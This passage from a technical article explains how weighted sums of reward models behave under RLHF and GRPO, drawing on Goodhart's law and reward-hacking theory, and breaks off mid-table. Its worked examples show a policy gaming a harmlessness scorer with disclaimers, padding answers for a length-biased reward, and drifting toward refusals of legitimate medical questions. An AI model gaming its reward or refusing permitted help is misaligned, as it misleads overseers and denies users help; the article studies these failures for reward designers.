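# Goodhart's law and the weights of multi-objective reward models

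## How several rewards become one training signal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 article on monetary policy. It applies especially to machine learning, where training largely consists of optimising a measure very hard. The problem can also arise when developers train a language model on several measures at once. For example, a chat assistant should be helpful and harmless, and a model that solves mathematics problems should be right and preferably brief. Developers often score each quality separately, multiply each score by a weight, and train the model to raise the sum. The weights are meant to reflect how much each quality matters, but under strong optimisation they can stop doing so, because the model gains most of its reward from whichever quality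 is easiest to raise.

### Reward models

Much of this training follows a recipe called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good human-written answers. They then ask annotators which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. In this last stage the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model before this stage is the base policy.

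The recipe relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities like politeness or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

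A lead of one point means that annotators should choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only the difference enters the formula, so, as Liu and colleagues note, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The zero of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. Its unit measures how predictably annotators choose one response over another, not how much the choice matters. This becomes a problem when someone adds the scores of two reward models. A point of helpfulness and a point of harmlessness both describe annotators' choices, but the fitting procedure gives no reason to think they are equally important.

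For mathematics and code, a program can compute the reward without annotators by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running tests. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe such checks as a stronger training signal than subjective human judgement. A component reward is any single score that goes into a combination, whether from a reward model or a program.

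### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The classic pair of objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, comes from Anthropic's early work on chat assistants, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with a model. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the harmlessness data, they attacked the model, for instance by asking for help robbing a bank, and picked the more harmful response. In early versions, workers had to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, which confused some of them and led to errors. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

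The two goals conflict, which is a good reason to keep their data separate. The safest reply to a dangerous request often gives no help, while the most helpful reply may assist a crime. An annotator who had to give one overall verdict would weigh the two goals differently from case to case, without recording how. The conflict also appeared in the results, as reward models trained on only one of the datasets did worse than chance on the other.

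Bai and colleagues collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness but trained a single reward model on the mixture. They varied the balance by changing the share of each kind of data and, in other experiments, by multiplying the harmlessness part of the training loss by a factor between 1 and 10. The trade-off was therefore built into the reward model before any policy training began. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, used the same separation to compare helpful-only models with models trained on both kinds of data. A more explicit method gives each objective its own scorer and combines the scores with a formula.

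### The weighted sum

For a prompt and a response with K component rewards r1 to rK, the usual formula is

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wK·rK

Each w is a weight, and R is the aggregate reward. The training algorithm receives only R, so with equal weights it treats a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness the same as one that scores 0.2 and 0.9.

Combining several rewards takes a line or two of configuration. According to the *GRPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's open-source training library, users supply a list of reward functions and, optionally, a list of weights. If they supply no weights, every function gets a weight of 1.0, regardless of what it measures or in what units. Often one component is the primary reward, usually correctness, and the others are auxiliary rewards that shape length, format or style. In *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference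 Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, Ichihara and Jinnai point out that developers have to choose the weights before training, and that a poor balance can leave some objectives overfitted or barely learned.

### The KL penalty

A reward model is most trustworthy on responses like those it learned from, and a policy that chases reward may wander far from them. Developers therefore often charge the policy for moving. Instead of the average of R alone, training maximises

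average R − β · KL(policy ‖ base policy)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the base policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows without limit as the policy shifts towards responses that the base policy would almost never produce. β sets the strength of this penalty. Doubling every weight in R has the same effect on this objective as halving β, so the weights control the overall optimization pressure on the policy as well as the balance between objectives.

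The KL penalty is often very small. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.001 and reported that the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.1-point advantage raises the predicted chance that annotators prefer a response from 50% to only about 52.5%. They suspected that they could have dropped the penalty. Hugging Face sets β to zero by default and calls omitting the penalty common practice. Without it, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to its starting point.

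### GRPO and a group of four

A raw score says little about whether a response was good *for its prompt*: 0.9 may be poor on an easy question and excellent on a hard one. Training algorithms therefore work with an advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than some comparison. An older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its comparison from an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt (64 in that work) and uses the group itself as the comparison. The advantage of response i is

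A_i = (R_i − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Every token of the response receives this same advantage. The update makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the update. Any KL penalty enters the loss as a separate term and does not change the advantage.

Suppose the policy answers a math question four times. A checker scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, a second function scores its brevity from 0 to 1, and both scores have a weight of 1.

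| Response | Correctness | Brevity | R | Advantage | Advantage if brevity has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, fairly short | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +1.4 | +1.26 |
| B: correct, long | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
| C: wrong, very short | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| D: wrong, fairly long | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.4 | −1.26 |

The four values of R average 1.0, and their distances from that average are 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7. The squares of those distances average 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each distance by 0.5 gives the advantages in the fifth column. Response B solved the problem and Response C did not, yet training barely reinforces B or discourages C. Halving the weight on brevity widens the gap between their advantages from 0.4 to about 1.26, so in this group, at least, changing the weight has roughly the effect a designer would expect.

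The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, notes that the division has the side effect of enlarging the advantages on prompts where the responses barely differ, such as questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. DeepSeekMath's formula takes a single reward for each response, and developers have since used it with sums of several rewards. According to *GDPO*, a paper that proposes an alternative for training with several rewards, recent work has done this by default, without examining whether GRPO is suitable.

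### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's claim that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". It also lists four mechanisms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, two of which matter most for reward models. In the regressional kind, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting hard on the measure partly selects for the mismatch. For example, a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets very tall players who are less good than you would expect from their height. In the extremal kind, optimisation leads to cases where the old correlation no longer holds at all, often with little warning.

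In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning the rare, large mismatches, and that long tails favour a harmful outcome.

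Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a sharper definition for training in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the reward used in training with the true reward, meaning what the designer wants. They call the pair hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the training reward while lowering the true one. Reward hacking happens when optimisation makes such a move.

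In their example, a cleaning robot's reward is a weighted sum, with a fixed amount for each room it cleans. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the designer assigns 1 to each. The robot's reward then ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1), although the true values are 2.5 and 3. If the kitchen is really worth 2, the same equal weights are harmless, since no two sets of rooms swap places. Wrong weights can therefore be harmless, at least when the robot has only a few fixed options.

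Skalse and colleagues prove that once every policy that mixes actions at random is allowed, which is the natural setting for a language model, two rewards avoid being hackable only if they order all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost every imperfect reward is then hackable, which means that hacking is possible but not necessarily likely. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which counts reward hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The definitions differ on a common training curve, where true quality rises and then falls but stays above its starting level. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers the decline, but the stricter one excludes it even though the developer would have done better to stop earlier. The wider definition is more useful for questions about weights, because a developer usually wants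 to know what an objective lost during training, even if the policy still beats its starting point overall.

### Pressure on the weights

The weights set an exchange rate between rewards. If correctness has weight 2 and brevity has weight 1, the aggregate reward stays the same when the policy gives up one unit of correctness for two units of brevity. The result of training also depends on how hard each reward is for the policy to earn. That difficulty depends on how often the policy already produces responses that earn the reward, and how far it would have to change to produce them reliably. Training therefore favors the rewards where the policy can most easily increase the aggregate.

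Cutting response D in the table to the length of response C would add 0.6 to its reward, and getting the answer right would add 1. Suppose that the policy can shorten its text on every attempt but finds the right answer only once in fifty. An attempt at brevity then adds 0.6 on average, and an attempt at correctness adds 0.02. By this crude arithmetic, the designer would have to multiply the weight on correctness by thirty to make the two equally attractive, and the right multiple would change as the policy improved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of flawed rewards, in which strong optimisation moves a policy into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores are easier to get there.

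When the aggregate reward rises during training but the most important objective stalls or falls, there are at least three possible causes, and the training curves alone may not be enough to distinguish them.

A weight can misstate what the designer wants. Suppose a designer would never trade a correct answer for a shorter one but leaves the weights on correctness and brevity at the default of 1.0. The policy will then give up correctness whenever doing so gains more brevity reward than it loses in correctness reward.

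The policy can also game one component of the reward. For example, if a reward model for helpfulness gives higher scores to longer answers, the policy learns to pad its answers.

The remaining cause is that one component can be harder to learn than another, even when both are valid. For example, a program correctly checks both the format of an answer and whether it is right, but the policy learns the format almost at once while its mathematics hardly improves. Bai and colleagues suspected that something similar happens with refusals, which take far less skill to learn than helpful answers.

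Unequal difficulty fits the formal definition of reward hacking least well. If every component is valid and the weights match the designer's priorities, then the aggregate is the true reward, so it cannot rank two policies in the wrong order. Each training step may improve the policy, but it can still end up far short of what it could have reached, for instance because it learned early on to write answers too short for the reasoning that hard problems need.

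These problems have different remedies. When the weights misstate the intended priorities, changing the weights fixes the problem. When the policy can game a component, lowering its weight reduces the incentive but leaves the flaw in place, so improving the scorer is a more direct fix. When some objectives are harder to learn than others, the weights and scorers may both be fine, and the remedy is then to change how the training procedure combines the rewards or the order in which it introduces them.

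## Theory: what a weighted sum pays the policy to do

One way to tell a misjudged weight from a flawed scorer or a hard objective is to start from an ideal case, in which every scorer is accurate and training works perfectly. In this case, the policy can represent any distribution over responses, and training finds the one that maximises the average of R minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. That distribution has an exact formula, but even then the weights are a poor guide to what the policy will do.

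### The best policy under a KL penalty

For each possible response to a prompt, take its probability under the base policy, multiply it by exp(R/β), and divide by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one:

new probability = base probability × exp(R/β) / Z

The survey by Liu and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, states this result, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for every response,

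R = β · log(new probability / base probability) + β · log Z

Now put this expression in place of R in the training objective, for any candidate policy at all. The base probabilities cancel, which leaves

objective = β · log Z − β · KL(candidate ‖ new policy)

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second is a penalty that is zero only when the candidate equals the new policy, so the new policy is the unique optimum.

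Under this formula, if response A has an aggregate reward 0.1 higher than response B, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.1/β). That is a factor of about 1.6 at β = 0.2, 7.4 at β = 0.05 and 22,000 at β = 0.01. When β is small enough, even a tiny difference in reward almost entirely determines which of the two responses the policy favors.

Real training only approximates this policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that algorithms such as PPO move toward it and come close when run near convergence on a flexible enough model. At the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a lead of 0.1 would multiply the odds by exp(100), so their runs almost certainly stopped well short of the optimum. The formula describes the policy that training moves toward, and a developer may stop at any point before reaching it.

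### How much each component gains

Shapira and colleagues wanted to know why this kind of training makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with a user's false belief. Their answer applies to any measurable property g of a response. Training changes the average of g by exactly Cov(g, exp(R/β)) / Z, where the covariance runs over responses from the base policy. When optimisation is weak (β is large), this is close to Cov(g, R) / β. Putting a component reward ri in place of g and writing R out as a weighted sum gives

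gain in ri ≈ (1/β) · (wi·Var(ri) + sum over the other components j of wj·Cov(ri, rj))

The weight wi appears, but it multiplies a variance. Two components with equal weights can gain very different amounts if the base policy's responses vary a lot on one and hardly at all on the other. Suppose the policy follows a requested format half the time and solves one problem in a hundred, and each success scores 1. The variances are 0.25 and about 0.01, so with equal weights and no correlation the format rate initially rises about 25 times as fast as the solution rate. On a problem that the policy never solves, the variance of correctness is zero, and raising its weight achieves nothing. (GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes these proportions again.)

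Changing a score's scale has the same effect as changing its weight. A score out of 10 with a weight of 1 gives the same aggregate as that score rescaled to be out of 1 with a weight of 10. Differences in scale are easy to miss with Bradley–Terry scores. A reward model trained on comparisons where raters nearly all agreed will tend to put wider gaps between responses than one trained on comparisons where raters were split, so equal weights may hide a large imbalance.

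Because of the covariance terms, a property can increase even if it has no weight of its own. For example, nobody rewards sycophancy on purpose, but if annotators slightly favour agreeable answers, the learned reward covaries with agreement and training produces more of it. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses predicted which way the policy's behaviour would change.

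*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that, as 1/β grows, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance under the current policy. A variance cannot be negative, so in this ideal setting stronger optimisation never lowers the average of the aggregate reward R. The average of a single component changes at a rate equal to that component's covariance with R under the current policy, which can be negative and can change sign as the policy changes. If the weights are positive, a rise in the aggregate shows only that at least one component has improved.

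### When refusals take over

In a hypothetical example of a component changing direction, an assistant receives a delicate medical question and can respond in three ways. Helpfulness has weight 1 and harmlessness has weight 2.

| Response | Base probability | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Refusal | 10% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Careless answer | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

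Applying the formula at several values of β gives these policies:

| β | Careful | Refusal | Careless | Mean helpfulness | Mean harmlessness | Mean R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 49% | 18% | 33% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 25% | 14% | 0.58 | 0.65 | 1.88 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 35% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2.03 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.88 | 2.07 |

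Under the base policy, helpfulness has a variance of 0.0405, harmlessness has a variance of 0.072, and their covariance is −0.006. The first-order formula therefore predicts gains of 0.0285/β for helpfulness and 0.138/β for harmlessness. The predicted gain for harmlessness is nearly five times as large, although its weight is only twice as large. At β = 1 the predictions are close to the true gains. At β = 0.2 the formula predicts a clear rise in helpfulness, but actual helpfulness is back at its level under the base policy.

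This happens because the policy runs out of careless answers to replace. At first, most of the extra reward comes from replacing them, and much of their probability moves to careful answers, which are more helpful. Once the careless answers are gone, the policy can increase its reward only by moving probability from careful answers to refusals, which score 0.1 higher. Stronger optimisation therefore reduces helpfulness to 0.30 while the aggregate still rises slightly.

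A developer who tested this reward at β = 0.2 could be fairly pleased, because careless answers have almost vanished, harmlessness has nearly doubled and average helpfulness has not changed. But refusals score higher than careful answers at any harmlessness weight above 1.75, and the weight here is 2, so stronger optimisation pushes the refusal rate above its current 35%. The developer might mistake that rate for a problem that a slightly different setting would fix. With a weight of 1.5, refusals are less common at β = 0.2, at about 17% of responses, and stronger optimisation reduces them to 4% at β = 0.05.

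A refusal is harmless and unhelpful, so both scores in this example are accurate and the policy isn't gaming either scorer. The weighted sum gives a refusal 2.1 points and a careful answer 2.0, so the policy learns to refuse. If the designer dislikes this result, they must value harmlessness at less than 1.75 times helpfulness, and the weight was wrong from the start. The mistake was hidden because the base policy rarely refused.

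A fourth kind of response is a careless answer with a safety disclaimer at the top. Suppose its true scores are those of any careless answer, 0.5 and 0.2, but the harmlessness model scores it 1.0 because of the disclaimer. Its aggregate is then 2.5, the highest of the four. If the base policy writes one in a thousand responses this way, with that share taken from the careless answers, the share rises to 2.5% at β = 0.2 and about 95% at β = 0.05. Measured harmlessness is then 0.99, but true harmlessness is about 0.23, worse than the base policy's 0.40, so the policy has gamed the harmlessness component. The designer could still put the careful answer on top by cutting the harmlessness weight below 0.75, but for someone who values harmlessness at 1.5, that would give too little weight to every real gain in safety just to offset this false one.

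### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty limits the damage from the rare, large errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied. It models the reward as true utility plus an error. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The paper gives financial returns as one example of a heavy-tailed distribution. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

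When the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies provably earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They behave like the base policy nearly all the time and very occasionally produce a response with an extremely high score. If the chance of a reward error above t is 1/t², a policy that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a divergence of about 0.08. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.00015. With an exponential tail, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10, however large the errors the policy targets. In the heavy-tailed case, the average reward can therefore rise enormously while almost every response, and so the true utility,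 stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues note that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, the cause is probably one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. The responses with the highest weighted sum of scores will therefore tend to be those on which a single scorer has made a large error. At extreme enough totals, that scorer will usually be the one with the heaviest tail.

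Giving a scorer with heavy-tailed errors a small weight offers little protection. Suppose scorer 1 has an error above t with probability 1/t² and a weight of 0.1, while scorer 2 has an error above t with probability 1/t⁴ and a weight of 1. The two errors are equally likely to add more than 10 points to the aggregate, but scorer 1's error is a hundred times likelier to add more than 100. Lowering scorer 1's weight raises the threshold above which its errors dominate, but a hard enough search will still pass that threshold.

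It is unclear how often this happens with language models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best of these in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, for a divergence of about 13. If a program awards only 0 or 1, its scores are bounded and cannot have a heavy tail. Clipping a reward model's scores also prevents a heavy tail, but it can distort a reward whose large values are real.

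Light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the error is also independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that with independent, light-tailed error and unbounded utility, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. They then give a counterexample without independence, in which the error is zero for very good and very bad responses, varies widely for mediocre ones, and averages zero at every level of quality. Selecting hard on the score then favours mediocre responses with large positive errors, and average utility returns to where it began. They suspect that some kind of dependence explains why reward models with apparently light tails still suffer overoptimisation in practice.

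*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses two cases in which the goal and the measure's error are dependent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting on the measure keeps raising the goal, even though the goal and the measure become uncorrelated among the selected cases. If the goal has an exponential distribution and a heavy-tailed error tends to be large where the goal is small, selection drives the goal to zero.

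### Objectives that are hard to measure or missing

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an economic version of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which an employer pays for several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. Their leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills reasonably well but curiosity and creative thinking badly, so when teachers earn a bonus for test scores, they put less effort into the rest of teaching.

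In their model the worker divides a limited amount of attention among tasks, and the employer chooses how strongly to reward each measured result. The employer has less reason to reward one task as the competing tasks get harder to measure. In an extreme case the best contract has no bonus. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous and attentive to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, and the builder will do some work without a bonus, then a fixed wage works better than any bonus for punctuality, even when the builder does not mind risk.

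The result depends on the tasks competing. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when work on one task makes the other easier, the employer should reward the measurable task more, not less.

The best weight on a component may therefore differ from its importance. Even if brevity matters a good deal and its score is accurate, the right weight on it may be small because the quality it competes with is scored poorly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this lesson to a self-driving car, whose designers can easily reward arriving fast without speeding or crashing but will struggle to reward accommodating other drivers. The analogy is loose in places, since a language model has no wage or leisure, and the closest equivalent to the builder's unpaid effort is the good behaviour that the base policy already has.

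In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the economics to a model of AI training. The system spreads a fixed budget of effort over many qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. For each quality, they compute a distortion index, the ratio of the system's effective weight on that quality to the weight the designer would want. Uncovered qualities have the lowest index, and Wang and Huang prove that these qualities never get more effort than the designer would choose. They also claim that a covered quality gets too much effort whenever its reward weight exceeds its true weight, but this does not follow when the budget is fixed. If one quality's reward weight is 10% above its true weight and another's is ten times its true weight, the second will draw effort away from the first. A designer should therefore compare the indices with one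 another rather than with 1.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study rewards that omit an objective entirely. In their model, people value several attributes that all draw on a shared resource, but the reward includes only some of them. They prove that if optimisation converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. If any were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a rewarded attribute and score higher. In their example, a content recommender is rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement quality, while its designers also care about content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first and then falls below its starting level.

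They also identify when the damage has no limit. Roughly, this happens when taking any attribute to an extreme eventually makes total value collapse, and the neglected attribute can fall far enough. No choice of weights on the attributes in the reward prevents this. In their model, it does help if the designer keeps revising the reward as the state of the world changes.

The theorem predicts worse outcomes than the covariance formula because it assumes that all objectives compete for the same resource and that nothing holds the system near its starting point. Under a KL penalty, an omitted objective starts to fall only if it covaries negatively with the aggregate. Politeness, for example, may survive training on correctness simply because rude answers are correct no more often than polite ones. Even so, a designer can't make a reward safe by leaving out its awkward terms. Skalse and colleagues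 found that a narrower reward is usually still hackable.

### Compromises that no weights select

Even if every scorer is accurate and no objective is missing, maximising a weighted sum cannot produce some reasonable compromises. The Pareto front is the set of policies for which no component can rise without another falling. On a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available point. Where the front bulges outwards, each point can be reached with some choice of weights. Where it curves inwards, the line passes the middle of the curve before it reaches the ends, so no choice of weights selects the middle. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) derives this limit from the supporting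 hyperplane theorem, and *ParetoHqD* (2025) observes that on a front that curves inwards throughout, only the two endpoints ever maximise a weighted sum.

The medical example could also include a partial answer that withholds the risky details, with helpfulness 0.4 and harmlessness 0.8. Neither the careful answer (0.8 and 0.6) nor the refusal (0.1 and 1.0) beats it on both scores, yet at every pair of weights one of them has a higher weighted sum. At the break-even harmlessness weight of 1.75, the careful answer and the refusal both score 1.85, while the partial answer scores 1.80.

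How much this matters depends on what the designer wants to average. A policy that gives the careful answer three times in seven and refuses otherwise has average helpfulness 0.40 and average harmlessness 0.83, slightly better than always giving the partial answer. If the policy can use any random mixture of responses, the front of *average* scores cannot curve inwards, and the weighted sum loses nothing. But each user gets only one reply, and a good average doesn't help someone who wanted a cautious partial answer and didn't get one. The limit therefore matters when the designer cares about balance within each response, or when the model can't learn the required mixture.

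Nonlinear formulas can in principle reach the points that a weighted sum misses. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that attempts to use several such formulas with PPO, including a smooth maximum over the objectives, failed in practice.

### A second component as a check on the first

Adding a component can give training a new way to go wrong, but it can also offset a flaw in another component. If a helpfulness model overrates long answers, a length penalty will reduce the reward for padding, and the combined reward may be harder to exploit than either part.

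The covariance formula gives a condition for this. Call the helpfulness model's error X. To first order, training changes the average error by

(1/β) · (w1·Cov(X, r1) + w2·Cov(X, r2))

where r1 is the helpfulness score and r2 the brevity score. The first term is normally positive, since errors raise the score they belong to. The second is negative if the responses that fool the helpfulness model tend to score badly on brevity. The check works when the second term outweighs the first. It also has a price, because the brevity reward discourages long answers that deserved their length. A good check is therefore a component that covaries strongly with the other scorer's errors and only weakly with true quality.

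Averaging several imperfect measures of the *same* goal reduces the errors they do not share. If four scorers have independent errors of equal size, the variance of their average error is a quarter of a single scorer's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to about 63%, and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 50%. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest such aggregation as a possible defence against Goodhart's law. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) caution in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that groups of reward models share systematic errors, so they reduce hacking without eliminating it.

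Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, make the most developed case for combining weak measures. They use a small set of true judgements to learn how to combine several proxy scores, then use the combination to steer a generative model. In language generation, image generation and the prediction of how proteins bind to small molecules, this brought the outputs closer to what the true reward would have selected. In their theory, no combination can recover information that every score lacks, and the guarantees on reward cover only weak optimisation, where the model stays near the responses on which they fitted the combination. They also show that a response can beat another on every proxy score and still be worse by the true reward, so they allow combinations in which a higher score sometimes counts against a response. A sum with positive weights rules this out.

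Correctness and brevity are different goals, however, and a reward that is easy to earn by itself can compete with the other reward instead of constraining it. Li and colleagues analyse a policy with two main options. Aiming for brevity always earns the brevity reward and earns the correctness reward with some small probability, say 10%. Aiming for correctness earns both rewards in the same 10% of cases, and otherwise earns correctness alone with probability ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the second option is correct 91% of the time, but with equal weights it earns an average reward of only 1.01, compared with 1.10 for aiming for brevity.

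The policy will favor correctness over brevity only if the weight on correctness is more than 1/ρ times the weight on brevity. This threshold is about 1.1 on this easy prompt and 50 on a prompt where ρ is 0.02. A designer who weights correctness twice as heavily as brevity will get solutions on the first prompt and short guesses on the second.

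## Theory: how the training algorithm alters the chosen weights

GRPO updates the policy using the advantage, which is the aggregate reward standardised within the group. This does little harm with a single reward, but with several, the component whose scores vary most dominates the advantage. On some prompts, standardising cancels the weights altogether.

### Spread as a hidden weight

The spread of a component reward is its standard deviation across the responses sampled for one prompt. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that a component's correlation with the advantage depends on its spread. If σi is the spread of component ri and σ is the spread of the sum R, then

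correlation of ri with the advantage = (σi² + covariances of ri with the other components) / (σ · σi)

The formula follows from the definition of the advantage, which is R minus a constant, divided by σ. The advantage's covariance with ri is therefore Cov(ri, R)/σ, where Cov(ri, R) is the variance of ri plus its covariances with the other components. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing this covariance by σi gives the correlation between the advantage and ri. When the components are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σi/σ.

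If two uncorrelated rewards each have a weight of 1 and their standard deviations are 1 and 5, their sum has a variance of 26, so σ is about 5.1. The rewards' correlations with the sum are about 0.20 and 0.98. The first reward therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the advantage, despite having the same weight as the second.

If the two rewards conflict, training can discourage responses that score well on the one with the smaller spread, even though its weight is positive. With a correlation of −0.5 between the rewards, the covariance is −2.5 and the first reward's correlation with the advantage is about −0.33. Responses that score well on the first reward then tend to receive negative advantages.

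Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, express the same effect as an effective weight. Standardise each component separately, by subtracting its group mean and dividing by its spread. GRPO's advantage is then a weighted sum of these standardised scores, in which each component has the weight

effective weight = chosen weight × spread of the component / spread of the weighted sum

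In the earlier group of four answers to a math question, the spread was 0.5 for correctness, about 0.32 for brevity, and 0.5 for their sum. The designer weighted both objectives at 1, but the effective weights were 1 for correctness and 0.63 for brevity.

The denominator contains every weight, so changing one weight alters the effective weights of all the components. In the example with spreads of 1 and 5, raising the first weight from 1 to 5 raises its effective weight from 0.20 to 0.71 and lowers the second effective weight from 0.98 to 0.71, even though the second weight itself stays the same. This matters to Girgis and colleagues because their algorithm adjusts the weights during training to keep certain behaviours within limits. In one of their simulations, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava, and the effective weights on the goal and the lava penalty swapped order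 about 150,000 steps into training.

The imbalance comes from adding rewards with different spreads. Within a single group, dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage by the same factor, so a point of correctness keeps the value relative to a point of brevity that the designer chose. Ichihara and colleagues find the same correlations for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division.

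The division does matter when one compares prompts. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that it rescales the whole update, and that one reward with a large scale can control the rescaling. In its example with three rewards, the third supplies about 91% of the total variance. If the reward with a spread of 5 varies on one prompt but is constant on another, an extra point of the other reward adds about 0.2 to the advantage on the first prompt and 1 on the second. That point therefore has five times the effect on the second prompt, even though the designer's weights are the same on both.

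Spreads also change as the policy learns. In the preceding section's example, the policy follows a format half the time and solves one problem in a hundred, so the format reward has a spread of 0.5 and the correctness reward has a spread of about 0.1. The effective weight on format therefore starts at about five times that on correctness. Once the policy nearly always follows the format, the spread of the format reward falls towards zero, and so does its effective weight.

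### Standardising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues propose standardising each reward within the group before adding them, which removes the effect of spread. When K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. For the two rewards with spreads of 1 and 5, the correlation is 0.71 for both. Scoring brevity out of 100 instead of out of 1 makes no difference, whereas under GRPO it could reverse the ranking of two responses. *GDPO* proposes the same step, followed by a second standardisation across the whole training batch. The theorem applies to an infinitely large group, but in a real group of eight or sixteen responses, the correlations depend on which ones the policy produced.

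Equal influence may not be what the designer wants, however. Here is the group of four again, with both methods:

| Response | Correctness, standardised | Brevity, standardised | Sum of the two | GRPO advantage |
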